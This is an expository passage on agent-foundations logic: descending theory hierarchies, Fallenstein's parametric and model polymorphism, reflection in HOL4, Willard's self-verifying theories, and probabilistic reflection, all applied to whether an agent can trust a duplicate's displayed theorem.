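The theories need not have a bottom level. Suppose D₀ proves that D₁ is sound, D₁ proves that D₂ is sound, and so on without end. An agent could then always approve a successor. In the simplest version, each Dₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁. This definition is circular, since each theory refers to the next and there is no last theory to start from. Even so, exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents the proof, which is due to Will Sawin and Fallenstein.

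The simple version is nevertheless inconsistent. The following argument is standard in outline and requires only PA and Gödel's second theorem. Let E be the statement "at least one of the theories D₀, D₁, D₂, … is consistent".

1. Suppose E holds, and let Dₖ be a consistent theory in the sequence.
2. Dₖ proves that Dₖ₊₁ is consistent, since this is the soundness schema for 0 = 1. So Dₖ proves E.
3. Dₖ contains PA, proves E and is consistent. So PA with E as an extra axiom is consistent.
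4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so PA with E proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes E.
5. D₀ contains PA, so it proves that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent, including D₁. But it also proves that D₁ is consistent.

Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the general result. If a program can list a sequence of consistent theories that extend PA, then PA cannot prove that each theory proves the next one consistent.

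Herreshoff's repair makes each theory's trust in the next conditional on a statement about ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory. The axioms that Dₙ adds to PA now have the form "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Dₙ₊₁ proves is true". If ZF is consistent, PA can prove the condition for any particular n by calculation, so Dₙ still proves Dₙ₊₁ sound. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for all n, because that would prove ZF consistent. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails, since it needs an arbitrary Dₖ to trust the next theory.

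The proof that D₀ is consistent begins inside ZF. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a ZF proof of a contradiction. The condition in Dₙ is then false, and PA proves this, so Dₙ is equivalent to PA. The theory before it, Dₙ₋₁, is equivalent to PA+1, the one before that to PA+2, and so on back to D₀, which is equivalent to PA+n. ZF proves that every theory PA+n is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then D₀ is consistent", and therefore also the contrapositive, "if D₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

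The second half of the argument takes place outside ZF. If D₀ were inconsistent, ZF could check a finite proof of the inconsistency. ZF would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. So D₀ is consistent if ZF is. The later theories are consistent too, because if Dₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Dₙ would prove both the consistency and the inconsistency of Dₙ₊₁, so Dₙ would be inconsistent as well.

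This idea predates the work on agents. In *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, Visser (1988) contrasted ascending hierarchies, in which reflection continues step by step in idealised time, with descending ones, which "rest on presumption". Łełyk and Walsh reprove his result using a condition about proofs in ZF that closely resembles Herreshoff's.

### The cost of endless descent

Each theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. Repeating the five-step argument with "ZF is consistent" as an added premise shows this. The premise makes the condition true for every n, so each theory trusts the next and the same contradiction follows. D₀ is consistent, so it must refute the premise. It therefore proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, although it can prove of any particular number that it does not.

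If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, this theorem is false, and an agent could act on it. Suppose someone offers to switch off a hospital's water pump and restart it when a program that searches for contradictions in ZF finds one. (This example is not from the literature on these theories.) If the goal is only that the pump eventually runs again, D₀ proves that the plan achieves it, but the pump would stay off forever because the program would never find a contradiction.

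Fallenstein avoids false theorems by letting each theory prove only that the next is consistent. Later theories in the sequence still prove less than earlier ones, but from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, which logicians use to measure a theory's strength. This is because the ordinals can't increase along the sequence and can't decrease forever.

Łełyk and Walsh show how much more than consistency an endless sequence could guarantee. A theory is 1-consistent if it never proves that a computation halts when the computation actually runs forever. It is 2-consistent if it also never falsely proves that a checkable condition holds permanently from some point on. The table applies their results to agents' goals, which Łełyk and Walsh do not discuss. It assumes that a program can list the theories and that a computation can settle what happens at any given time.

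| What each theory proves about the next | Can all the theories have this property? | A goal for which the guarantee is enough |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, and they can all be sound | The system never overwrites a certain file |
| It is 1-consistent | Yes | Every request eventually gets an answer |
| It is 2-consistent | No | After some date, no further errors occur |
| It is sound | No | Any goal that arithmetic can express |

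Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov each asked whether more complicated sequences could get past the limit at 2-consistency. Łełyk and Walsh show that some can, depending on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic. An agent could not use them, because no program can list the axioms of all the theories involved.

The first row is enough for the lemma in the display case, if both programs always finish within a fixed time. The lemma says that the old and new programs give the same output on every input. If it were false, the outputs would differ on some input, and even a weak theory could prove this with a proof that traces both computations. A consistent theory that contains PA therefore can't prove the lemma unless it is true, so an agent whose theory proves the device's theory consistent may accept the lemma.

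None of these sequences helps with an exact duplicate. An agent that reasons in D₀ accepts theorems from a machine that uses D₁, but the agent's duplicate also uses D₀. The remedy for T+ω doesn't carry over either, because D₀ isn't made up of the theories below it. A proof in D₀ may use the axiom that D₁ is sound, and the theories further down the sequence need not contain that axiom.

Time makes this worse in a chain of successors. The theories get weaker from one agent to the next, while messages go from earlier agents to later ones. A parent in D₀ can vouch for everything its successor in D₁ will prove, but the successor can't accept a lemma that the parent left in a notebook, unless the notebook also contains the proof or shows that a weaker theory was enough. The display case concerns work that another machine has already done, so the successor would need trust in exactly the direction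 that these theories don't provide. (This application to the display case is an addition to the published work.)

### Reflection in the HOL4 theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar built one step of such a hierarchy in working software. They used the proof assistant HOL4, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which is strong enough for most ordinary mathematics. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, explains that few people had tried to model verification systems inside themselves, and that theory alone might give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie.

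The construction uses two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 works, and inner HOL is a description of the same logic as a mathematical object inside outer HOL. Earlier work in HOL4 had established that every statement provable in inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL, where a model is a structure that gives the symbols a meaning and satisfies the axioms.

That theorem alone isn't enough to derive A in outer HOL, because "A is true in every model" is still a claim about the formula A. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wrote a program that constructs a particular model in which the inner symbols have the same meaning as the outer ones. The program works through a statement piece by piece and produces a proof that the two meanings match. It is about 1,800 lines long, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. The result is the theorem "if inner HOL proves A,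 then A" for almost any A the user supplies, including false statements. When A is false, the theorem amounts to the claim that inner HOL does not prove A.

This needs an extra assumption because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that one can't reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, and it provides enough sets to build the model.

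In the display case, an agent that works in outer HOL and assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists can accept A from a device that proves theorems in plain HOL. It passes at the belief level. An exact duplicate of the agent makes the same assumption and may use it in its proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar consider an inner proof that shows only "if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, then A". To conclude A from this proof, the agent must assume two such cardinals, one larger than the other. In general, trusting a reasoner that assumes n such cardinals requires assuming n + 1. Fallenstein and Kumar also use a version of this hierarchy for model polymorphism, a method for approving successors in which every successor has the same theory.

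A single step is still useful when the trusted checker never changes. Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If every update must keep the same proof checker and the same replacement mechanism, the designers need to justify the checker and its logic only once. They don't need a principle that works repeatedly unless an update may change the replacement mechanism.

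Milawa, another prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, lets its user replace the whole proof checker, given a proof that the old checker could also prove everything the new one accepts. This avoids the question of whether either checker is sound, but it doesn't solve the display case. Although a duplicate's checker trivially meets the condition, the display shows only the theorem, with no proof to check.

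### What verified provers establish about themselves

Verifying a prover involves two claims. The first is that its kernel, the small program that checks every proof, accepts only correct derivations in its logic, and the second is that correct derivations lead to true conclusions. The first claim is about a program, and no theorem of logic prevents a prover from establishing it about its own code. In the display case, the agent needs the first claim to infer □A from the display, and the second to infer A from □A.

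*What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) reports that the prover Candle already provides a certified kernel for HOL Light, a relative of HOL4. Certifying a kernel of the kind the paper studies requires many facts about the underlying logic, and some of these cannot be proved in that same logic because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Writing the program more carefully does not remove this difficulty.

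*HOL in HOL* (2026) recounts how John Harrison handled the second claim for HOL Light by proving two versions of its logic sound and consistent. For the version without the axiom of infinity, which states that an infinite collection exists, he worked in full HOL Light. For the version with that axiom, he had to extend HOL Light with a further axiom postulating a very large universe of sets. In both cases he worked in a stronger system than the one he proved sound.

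*HOL in HOL* formalises this division in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Without the axiom of infinity, HOL has finite models and can't express enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem to apply to it. An agent that used full HOL could trust a device with this weaker logic without any new assumption. But the device could not do the general arithmetic needed to prove a lemma about every possible input, so the agent would not get the kind of theorem it wanted from the display.

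### Belief in soundness outside the logic

The people who use these provers rely on them without a proof of soundness that is free of further assumptions. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, the 2021 forum post that places an agent's belief in soundness outside its logic L, takes this reliance as a model. Its author points out that people reason in formalisable ways every day without first proving that their reasoning is sound.

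The author defends the proposal with an argument about meaning. Soundness depends on a semantic map, which assigns each formula of L something in the world. The map doesn't assign itself to any formula, so L can't even state that its theorems are true under the map. On this view, Löb's theorem shows only that a logic can't determine its own interpretation, not that an agent has to distrust its proofs.

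The commenter who objected that the belief creates a larger logic L′ accepted part of this. Alfred Tarski proved that a logic of this kind cannot define truth for its own statements. But he also showed how to build a stronger logic that defines truth for the weaker one, and that stronger logic can express the claim that L is sound. L′ is related to L as T+1 is to T, so an agent with the belief is no better able to trust its exact duplicate than an agent at T+1 is.

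The author even said that the other machine could work with an inconsistent extension of L if it delivered only valid proofs in L. This fits a subordinate prover, a machine one level down. The author also resisted describing the agent as a reasoner in L′, because justifying L′ would take a still stronger logic, and so on without end. That regress is the hierarchy T+1, T+2, T+3, and calling its first step a belief instead of an axiom doesn't remove the later steps.

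The commenter also complained that the post describes no new agent, and that an observer's attitude to the existing agent doesn't make it more capable.

Turning the belief into a rule for action supplies the missing design. The agent would still prove theorems only in L, but it could do X once L proves either Safe(X) or "L proves Safe(X)". This is Weaver's simple rule with at most one box. If the duplicate also keeps its belief out of its proofs and displays only what it has derived in L, the agent can do X and so passes at the action level, though it still can't assert A. The problem of the missing count returns if the duplicate displays theorems it has merely accepted from other displays.

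## Giving every successor the same theory

In all the sequences of theories described so far, the successor's theory differs from its parent's, so they don't help a duplicate, which has the same theory as the agent. Benja Fallenstein found a way to give every agent in a chain the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present it in their 2013 paper as "parametric polymorphism", a programming term for code that works the same way whatever type of data it receives. Here a proof has to work the same way whatever the value of an unspecified number.

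### A theory with an unspecified number

Start with a sound theory T that contains PA, and add a new constant, κ (the Greek letter kappa), to its language. It stands for some natural number, but no axiom gives its value. The new theory, Tκ, has the axioms of T and one further axiom for each statement A:

If Tκ proves A, and κ > 0, then A[κ − 1].

A[κ − 1] is the statement A with κ − 1 in place of κ. For example, if A is "the file is intact at time 10 + κ", then A[κ − 1] is "the file is intact at time 10 + κ − 1". If κ doesn't occur in A, A[κ − 1] is the same as A. As with uniform reflection, the schema also covers statements with a variable.

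Like the axioms of the inconsistent theory PA*, these axioms refer to provability in their own theory. Tκ is nevertheless sound for every κ, as one can show by induction.

- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so every new axiom is true.
- Suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything Tκ proves is true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves A, the new axiom says that A holds with n in place of κ, and this is true by the supposition.

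Löb's theorem still applies to Tκ, but it doesn't make the theory inconsistent, because the new axioms are weaker than the soundness schema. If κ does not occur in A, the axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then □A → A", where □ now means provability in Tκ. Taking 0 = 1 for A shows that Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". It can't go on to prove that it is consistent, because it can't prove κ > 0. All its theorems are true when κ is 0, so κ > 0 can't be one of them.

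The agent also cannot generalise from a theorem about κ to the same theorem about every number. If it could, it would obtain □A → A for every A that does not contain κ, and Tκ would be inconsistent.

Tκ is weaker than it looks, because it proves exactly the same statements without κ as T does. Replacing κ with 0 throughout a proof in Tκ turns each new axiom into a conditional with the false condition 0 > 0. T can prove every such conditional, so the result is a proof in T. The extra strength of Tκ appears only in conditionals. Tκ proves "if κ ≥ n, then A" exactly when T+n proves A, where T+n is the theory n steps up the hierarchy of soundness schemas. If the starting theory is PA, for example, Tκ does not prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but it does prove that they all do if κ > 0. Tκ thus contains the whole finite hierarchy, without any axiom that specifies which level is the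 right one.

### Approving an equal

To use Tκ, an agent needs a rule for acting that mentions κ. Suppose time passes in steps and the goal is a condition that must hold at every step, such as "nobody has overwritten the file". An action is safe through time n if, once the agent takes it, the condition will hold at every step up to and including n. At time t, the agent takes an action only after proving in Tκ that the action is safe through t + κ.

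At time 10, a parent considers building a successor that has the parent's theory and rule and will act from time 11 onwards. The parent can reason as follows.

1. If the successor takes an action c at time 11, then Tκ proves that c is safe through 11 + κ. This follows from the successor's program.
2. If κ > 0, then c is safe through 11 + (κ − 1), which is 10 + κ. This is the new axiom.
3. If κ = 0, the parent needs safety only through time 10. The successor has not acted by then, so the parent only has to check that the building work itself does no harm.
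4. If the successor does nothing, the default outcome remains.
5. So building the successor is safe through 10 + κ.

The same reasoning applies to a successor that waits until time 12 or later, since its theorem then extends further. The parent's rule requires exactly the statement in line 5, so the parent may build the successor. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and the chain can continue indefinitely.

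κ still drops by one step, but the passage of time makes up for the loss, because the successor acts one step later and has to look one step further ahead.

An outside observer can conclude more from line 5 than the parent can. The theorem is true for every value of κ, so building the successor is safe through any time, whether 15 or 5,000,000. Although the agents plan as though they had a limited horizon, they never reach it.

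The rule suits goals that can fail at a definite time. These include goals with a deadline, such as pressing a button by time 100, which fails at time 100 if nobody has pressed it. The rule does not suit a goal with no deadline, such as "someone presses the button eventually". Suppose an agent sees that its successor will press the button only after proving that the goal requires it, or wait only after proving that someone will press it later. The agent can then conclude "if κ > 0, someone will press it", but this does not cover κ = 0, so the agent has no justification for waiting. The same gap protects the design from the procrastination paradox.

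### Model polymorphism

A later version of the idea, which Fallenstein and Kumar call model polymorphism, replaces the special constant κ with an ordinary variable t. This variable represents the number of strongly inaccessible cardinals an argument may use. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented model polymorphism in the HOL4 theorem prover, assuming that there is an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

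In outline, an agent at time 10 has to prove that for every t, if there are t such cardinals, its action is safe through 10 + t. A successor at time 11 has to prove the same with 11 in place of 10. Trusting a proof requires one more cardinal than the proof uses, so a parent with t cardinals can trust the successor's theorem for t − 1. That theorem covers safety through 11 + (t − 1), which is 10 + t. The name comes from the models of the logic that the cardinals supply, which may differ slightly from one value of t to the next.

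MIRI reports that the most important unforeseen difficulty in implementing the theory came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one theorem hold for many types of object. Any description of HOL within HOL has to reproduce polymorphism without changing its meaning.

### The remark about identical systems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's remark about naturalistic trust was about this construction. Its agents are syntactically equivalent, meaning that their axioms are the same symbol for symbol. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not find it obvious that an agent could therefore use a theorem from a physically identical system.

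Their axioms and rule for acting settle much of it. (The derivations from here to the end of the discussion of the relay are not in the 2013 paper.) Suppose the duplicate displays a lemma A that doesn't mention κ, such as "the rewritten program gives the same output as the old one on every input". If the agent's own prover had derived A, the agent could assert A. From the display it gets □A, which the new axiom turns into "if κ > 0, then A". To remove the condition, it would need □A → A, and by Löb's theorem Tκ proves this only for statements it already proves. A is one of those statements here, but proving □A → A is, as before, no easier than proving A. The agent therefore fails the test at the belief level, though it comes closer than an agent that gets only □A.

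The condition also keeps track of how many times a statement has passed from one machine to another. A duplicate that has only read A on another machine's display can't display A itself. It has proved only "if κ > 0, then A", and an agent that reads this statement can conclude "if κ > 1, then A". After a thousand such steps the statement is "if κ > 999, then A". This count is part of the theorem, so a display can't omit it, whereas under Weaver's rule a display might omit the number of boxes and leave the agent unable to act.

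### Acting on the duplicate's lemma

At the action level, the agent does better than the 2013 remark might suggest. Let X again be the replacement of the old program with the rewritten one at time 10. The agent has proved that if A holds, then X is safe at all times. It needs to prove that X is safe through 10 + κ, and it can consider separately the case where A holds and the case where it doesn't.

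- If κ > 0, the display gives A, so X is safe at all times, and in particular through 10 + κ.
- If κ = 0, X has to be safe only through time 10. The new program first runs at time 11, so the agent can check this without the lemma.

The agent may therefore do X. It passes the original display case at the action level, and because Tκ is sound for every value of κ, it still refuses any unsafe action. However, it must rule out immediate harm itself. If writing a wrong pair of numbers into the registers triggers the penalty within the same step, the lemma from the display doesn't help, because the agent has nothing to cover the case κ = 0.

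The same is true of the notebook. An agent that reads a lemma it wrote down last week can conclude that the lemma holds if κ > 0, and it can then act if the action does no immediate harm.

### One step short

The duplicate may instead display a verdict on an action, such as "X is safe through 10 + κ". This statement mentions κ, so the agent loses a step by adopting it. Suppose κ is 5, which only an outside reader knows. The agent at time 10 then has to prove safety through time 15.

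| Source of the theorem | Safe through, as proved | Safe through, once the agent has adopted it | What the agent needs at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own prover, for an action at 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A successor, for an action at 11 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| The duplicate, for an action at 10 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| The agent's earlier self, for an action at 3 | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The successor's theorem is just long enough, while the duplicate's is one step too short. Raising κ doesn't help, because both the theorem and the requirement grow with it. So an agent that has watched its duplicate decide to do X at time 10 can't use that decision to justify doing X at time 10 itself, although it would trust any decision the same machine made at time 11.

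The shortfall is useful because it stops a prediction from justifying itself. When Omega, the reliable predictor, tells the agent which action it is about to take, the agent can infer that a proof of safety through 10 + κ exists, because it knows that it acts only on proofs. But from this it may conclude only that the action is safe through 9 + κ, which is too little to act on. Each act of trust has to refer to a later decision, so no circle of agents can rely on one another at a single moment. This protection is excessive when the agent has verified that its duplicate's display shows only what the duplicate's prover has derived.

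The agent can often ask its duplicate for a lemma instead of a verdict. Suppose X is the installation of a new successor whose program is long and hard to analyse. The duplicate's verdict, "installing it is safe through 10 + κ", is one step short. But most of the duplicate's work went into proving a lemma that the program takes no action without first finding a proof that meets the rule. Because this lemma does not mention κ, the agent has it whenever κ > 0 if the duplicate displays it, and can then add the short argument about horizons itself. The duplicate can pass on any theorem without κ in the same way. The one-step loss matters when the agent sees only what its duplicate decided to do.

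### Building a device that obeys the display

An agent that can't act on a verdict might build a simple device that can. At time 10, it could install a relay that watches the display. From time 11, the relay would carry out any action c that the duplicate shows to be safe, provided that the theorem meets the standard for the time at which the relay acts.

At time 11, the standard is safety through 11 + κ. The agent can approve the relay by the same five steps it uses for a successor. If the relay does c at time 11, then Tκ proves that c is safe through 11 + κ. So if κ > 0, c is safe through 10 + κ. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove about the relay's actions. With κ = 5, the duplicate's theorem establishes safety through time 16, from which the agent can conclude that c is safe through time 15, as it requires.

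The relay can't reuse an old theorem. A theorem that X is safe through 10 + κ would only let the agent conclude that X is safe through time 14, no matter who does X or when. The duplicate has to prove a new theorem about doing X at time 11, so the relay doesn't help when the action can't wait.

If the action can wait, the agent always lags one step behind a device it was willing to build. At time 11, the relay does X because of the display. An unmodified agent standing next to it still can't, because its own standard has moved to time 16 and the display gives it only 15.

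Whether this counts as naturalistic trust depends on how strictly one reads the definition, which requires the duplicate's output to license the same actions as the agent's own. The agent's own theorem about X at time 11 would license doing X at time 11, while the duplicate's theorem licenses setting up a relay beforehand, and X still happens. A designer who cares only about what gets done may accept this if a one-step delay is harmless. Read literally, the definition is not met, because the agent can act directly on its own theorem but needs the relay to act on the duplicate's.

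An agent that would rather act through a relay than in person would presumably also approve a rewrite of itself that obeys the display, so the designer could improve the agent by starting with that rule. The agent may then take an action b at time t once Tκ proves "b is safe through t + κ" with any particular number of boxes in front, which is Weaver's rule applied to Tκ. In the display case, the agent has the duplicate's verdict with one box in front, so it can do X at time 10 without a relay or a delay.

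Weaver's rule alone does not let an agent approve successors in general terms, but Weaver's rule combined with Tκ does. A statement such as "Tκ proves that c is safe through 11 + κ" is about the code number of a sentence. The symbol κ occurs in the coded sentence but not in the statement about it, so replacing κ with κ − 1 leaves the statement unchanged. If κ > 0, the parent can therefore remove the boxes one at a time, and only removing the last one changes what remains, by replacing κ with κ − 1. If a successor's theorem says that c is safe through 11 + κ, the parent can conclude that c is safe through 10 + κ without knowing how many boxes the theorem was behind.

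The combined design therefore approves successors with its own theory and rule, and acts at once on a duplicate's verdict. It is also safe, because if Tκ proves a statement with boxes in front, Tκ also proves the statement without them, so the statement is true for every value of κ. However, the agent still can't assert what the duplicate has proved. Also, if the duplicate decides at time 10 by proving a statement with an unknown number of boxes in front, the agent can't copy the decision at time 10 unless it can bound that number.

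### What identical axioms do not supply

Syntactic equivalence does solve one problem with descending hierarchies, in which each agent can prove less than its parent. In Fallenstein's construction, the millionth agent can prove everything the first one could.

But the agent's reasoning about the duplicate doesn't depend on their having the same axioms. If the device ran on plain T, the agent would still conclude "if κ > 0, then A" from a lemma that doesn't mention κ. It can also make some use of a device with a stronger theory. If a prover in T+n displays A, the agent can conclude "if κ > n, then A". It may then act on A if it can show directly that the action is safe through time 10 + n. The agent's trust depends on the strength of the other reasoner's theory and on the times involved. The two reasoners need not be identical, and the condition on κ remains even if they are.

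Some proposals give identity a larger role. A commenter under *Naturalistic trust among AIs* argued that the agents should be described as computer programs rather than in provability logic. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way. But a program can easily check whether another's text is identical to its own, and programs can use this check to form cliques. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players can cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. The commenter acknowledged that requiring identical text is restrictive, and suggested using any computable test that never wrongly declares two programs equivalent, even if it misses some equivalent pairs.

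A clique of this kind would let the agent use the display from the start, but it would not change what the agent can prove. The agent learns that the device would act as it does, but it still has no proof that acting this way is safe, so the designer has to supply that judgement from outside.

A comment under *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* makes a similar proposal for successors. The parent would check only that its successor takes no action without a proof of safety in T, and builds no further agent without the same restrictions. One drawback, which the comment acknowledges, is that no agent in the series could ever improve its basic logic. Another is that the parent establishes only that the successor follows the rule, not that following it leads to safe results. In Fallenstein's construction, the parent does prove a claim about results, at least through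 10 + κ.

### The open problems of 2015

MIRI held a workshop on these questions in the summer of 2015. Abram Demski wrote up the open problems in the forum post *Vingean Reflection* and credited the ideas to the group. By then, two designs dealt with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. One was model polymorphism, a name the post also uses for parametric polymorphism. The other was the "consistency waterfall", an infinite sequence of sound theories that each prove only the consistency of the next.

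Fallenstein credits the waterfall to joint work with Paul Christiano. Each theory Tₙ adds one axiom to PA: if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Fallenstein conjectured that all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal as PA, but had not had time to check. The waterfall works only for goals that require something never to happen. More ambitious goals would need each theory to prove more about the next. But a known limit, which Łełyk and Walsh take as their starting point, rules out going as far as 2-consistency for any sequence that a program can list.

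Although both designs solved the standard examples, the workshop participants were not satisfied with either. Demski called the situation awkward because it had become hard to say what was still wrong. One of the group's concerns was naturalistic trust in copies of oneself, which the post breaks down into separate test problems.

In the imitation problem, an agent would like to take the action that its copy has just chosen. According to the post, an agent using model polymorphism trusts its copy's future decisions but not its current one, so it can't imitate the copy. This is consistent with the one-step shortfall. Waterfall agents trust their "children" and could copy a child's decision if parent and child somehow faced it at the same time, but they can't imitate an exact copy this way because it is not a child.

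The notebook problem is whether an agent can use a theorem it wrote down earlier. According to the post, most designs cannot. This is right about asserting the theorem, but it seems too harsh about acting on it under model polymorphism, because a lemma that doesn't mention κ is good enough for any action that does no immediate harm.

A third test, which the post calls the "AI suicide problem", concerns an agent that examines its own program. If the agent can't prove that it will be safe in the future, a strict safety rule may lead it to shut itself down. A waterfall agent in Tₙ avoids this by rewriting itself to use Tₙ₊₁, which it can trust, but it has to rewrite itself again each time it examines its code. An agent that uses model polymorphism can leave itself unchanged, because its future self has the same program and is the kind of successor it approves.

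Yudkowsky argued that this passes the third test only technically. The agent trusts its later self just because that self is later. In his view, it still wants its successors to be modified, but the passage of time now does this for it. The rule for acting partly supports him. Although the program never changes, the standard it applies changes from 10 + κ to 11 + κ, and this change makes the later self trustworthy. Demski wrote that he was not sure how to state a stronger test that would capture the complaint.

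The commenter who raised the Omega case drew the opposite conclusion. They thought model polymorphism was on the right track because every decision should rest on verification that some version of the agent has actually carried out. If so, any good design should include something like the step lost between the duplicate and the agent. The combination with Weaver's rule suggests that this step need not always prevent action, as long as a count of boxes serves the same purpose.

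### Theories that assert their own consistency

All these designs keep full arithmetic and limit what the agent may assert about its own proofs. The logician Dan Willard spent decades studying the alternative of weakening the arithmetic until a theory can consistently assert its own consistency.

The diagonal lemma allows one to add the axiom "this theory, including this axiom, is consistent" to almost any theory. The result is usually inconsistent, even if the original theory was not, because it proves its own consistency and so falls under Gödel's second theorem. Willard found exceptions among theories that don't prove that every two numbers have a product. If such a theory still proves that every two numbers have a sum, it can have an axiom stating its own consistency for semantic tableaux, a method of proof that breaks statements down into their parts and doesn't allow free use of lemmas.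 If it doesn't even prove that every number has a successor, it can have an axiom stating its consistency for ordinary proofs.

These theories can still prove a good deal. Instead of addition and multiplication, they have operations that never produce a number larger than their inputs, such as subtraction and division. These operations are enough to state that a particular sum is correct without assuming that every sum exists. Willard's systems can prove versions of all of PA's theorems of the form "every number passes this check", and the lemma about the two programs has that form if both programs always finish within a fixed time.

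An agent using such a theory would know that its duplicate, which uses the same theory, never displays a contradiction. It might hope to infer the duplicate's lemma by the argument that works for the consistency waterfall. In that argument, if the lemma were false, it would have a provable counterexample, which would contradict the duplicate's proof.

The inference fails because the theory would have to prove that whenever A is false, a proof of its falsity exists. The code of that proof may be far larger than the input, and a theory without multiplication can't prove that such a large number exists. If it could, Gödel's argument would apply and the theory would be inconsistent. Willard's theories therefore prove only an approximation to their own soundness schema, in which the numbers that a provable statement refers to must stay below a bound.

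In the display case, the agent could accept a duplicate's theorem only for inputs up to a limited size, whereas Fallenstein's construction limits time. The time limit is less of a problem because the agent can make up a lost step by deciding one step earlier. It has no such remedy for the missing large numbers, and it has also given up ordinary multiplication to be sure that its duplicate will never display 0 = 1.

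## Trusting a duplicate by degrees of probability

The display case assumed hardware that never makes an error. A commenter under *Naturalistic trust among AIs* objected that every real prover has some chance of error, and that even a tiny chance would ruin both the argument from Löb's theorem and Weaver's remedy. An agent that can't rule out a fault can't prove □A from the display, but it can still assign the displayed theorem a probability and act on the theorem if that probability is high enough for the stakes.

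### Chains of fallible provers

Suppose a theorem reaches the agent through 1,000 duplicates, each of which relied on the display of the one before. If each is 99.9 per cent reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that none of them failed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The theorem may be true even if one failed, since a faulty machine can display a true statement by accident, but then the display is not backed by a proof.

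In the register example, the agent needs a probability of about 98 per cent. If it treats any failed link as a wrong answer, it can rely on a chain of 19 such machines but not on a chain of 20. Probability limits the length of a chain without anyone displaying a count of boxes. An endless chain like that of the thesis advisors gets no support, because the product of the probabilities falls to zero.

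The commenter thought that a chain of trust should also supply the proof on demand, so that someone would check it roughly every N steps and become an authority for the machines further along. If every fiftieth machine checks the proof, no display is more than 50 links from a checked proof, and the chance that all the links back to one hold is at least 95 per cent, leaving aside errors in the checking itself.

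The 37 per cent figure holds only if the machines fail independently, which is doubtful for duplicates. (This point and the calculations above do not come from the thread.) Duplicates share any design fault, unlike a stray electrical fault, which affects one machine at a time. If the whole 0.1 per cent chance of failure comes from a fault in the shared program that affects every machine in the same way, either all 1,000 fail or none does, and the chance of no failure is still 99.9 per cent. For the same reason, agreement among duplicates is poor evidence that the design is correct. The agent also shares the fault, so it may miss the error when it checks the proof itself.

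### What an error rate leaves unsettled

Another participant replied that a real reasoner would indeed need probabilities, but expected it to keep using deductive logic to reason about another AI's source code. Probabilities would connect the result to the physical world, where the processor is imperfect and the agent doesn't know the code for certain. The participant conceded that the Löbian problems might simply disappear in a probabilistic setting, but saw no reason to think this overwhelmingly likely.

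If the agent divides the work in this way, the error rate applies only to the claim that a proof exists. A device that is 99.9 per cent reliable gives the agent □A with a probability of 99.9 per cent. To get a probability for A, the agent also has to judge how likely A is if T proves it. T can't prove for every A that □A implies A, but a designer can give the agent 99.99 per cent confidence in T as a starting assumption. The agent would then assign A a probability of at least 99.8 per cent and could do X unless the stakes were very high.

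This may be all a practical designer needs for a device that proves theorems in T. But an exact duplicate of the new agent displays statements to which it has assigned a high probability, not just theorems. The agent therefore has to decide how far to trust probabilities that came from its own method.

### A system that knows its own probabilities approximately

A system that reasons about its own probabilities can run into a version of the liar paradox. Let G be the sentence "the system assigns G a probability below 30 per cent", and suppose the system always knows exactly what probability it assigns to any sentence. Then it cannot consistently assign G any probability. If it assigns G less than 30 per cent, it knows that G is true and must assign it 100 per cent. If it assigns G 30 per cent or more, it knows that G is false and must assign it zero.

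Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided the paradox by making the system's knowledge of itself slightly imprecise. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their work as a loophole in Tarski's theorem about truth. Write P(B) for the probability the system assigns to a statement B. Their reflection principle covers every statement B and all rational numbers a and b:

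If a < P(B) < b, then P("a < P(B) < b") = 1.

The system can therefore know the probability it assigns to a sentence to within any margin, but it may not know the exact value. By the reasoning just given, the principle rules out every value of P(G) above or below 30 per cent, so P(G) is exactly 30 per cent. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, and in any narrower interval around 30, but it assigns only a 30 per cent probability to the claim that P(G) is below 30 per cent. Christiano and his co-authors proved that, for any consistent theory, some assignment of probabilities obeys the reflection principle and gives every axiom of the theory a probability of 1.

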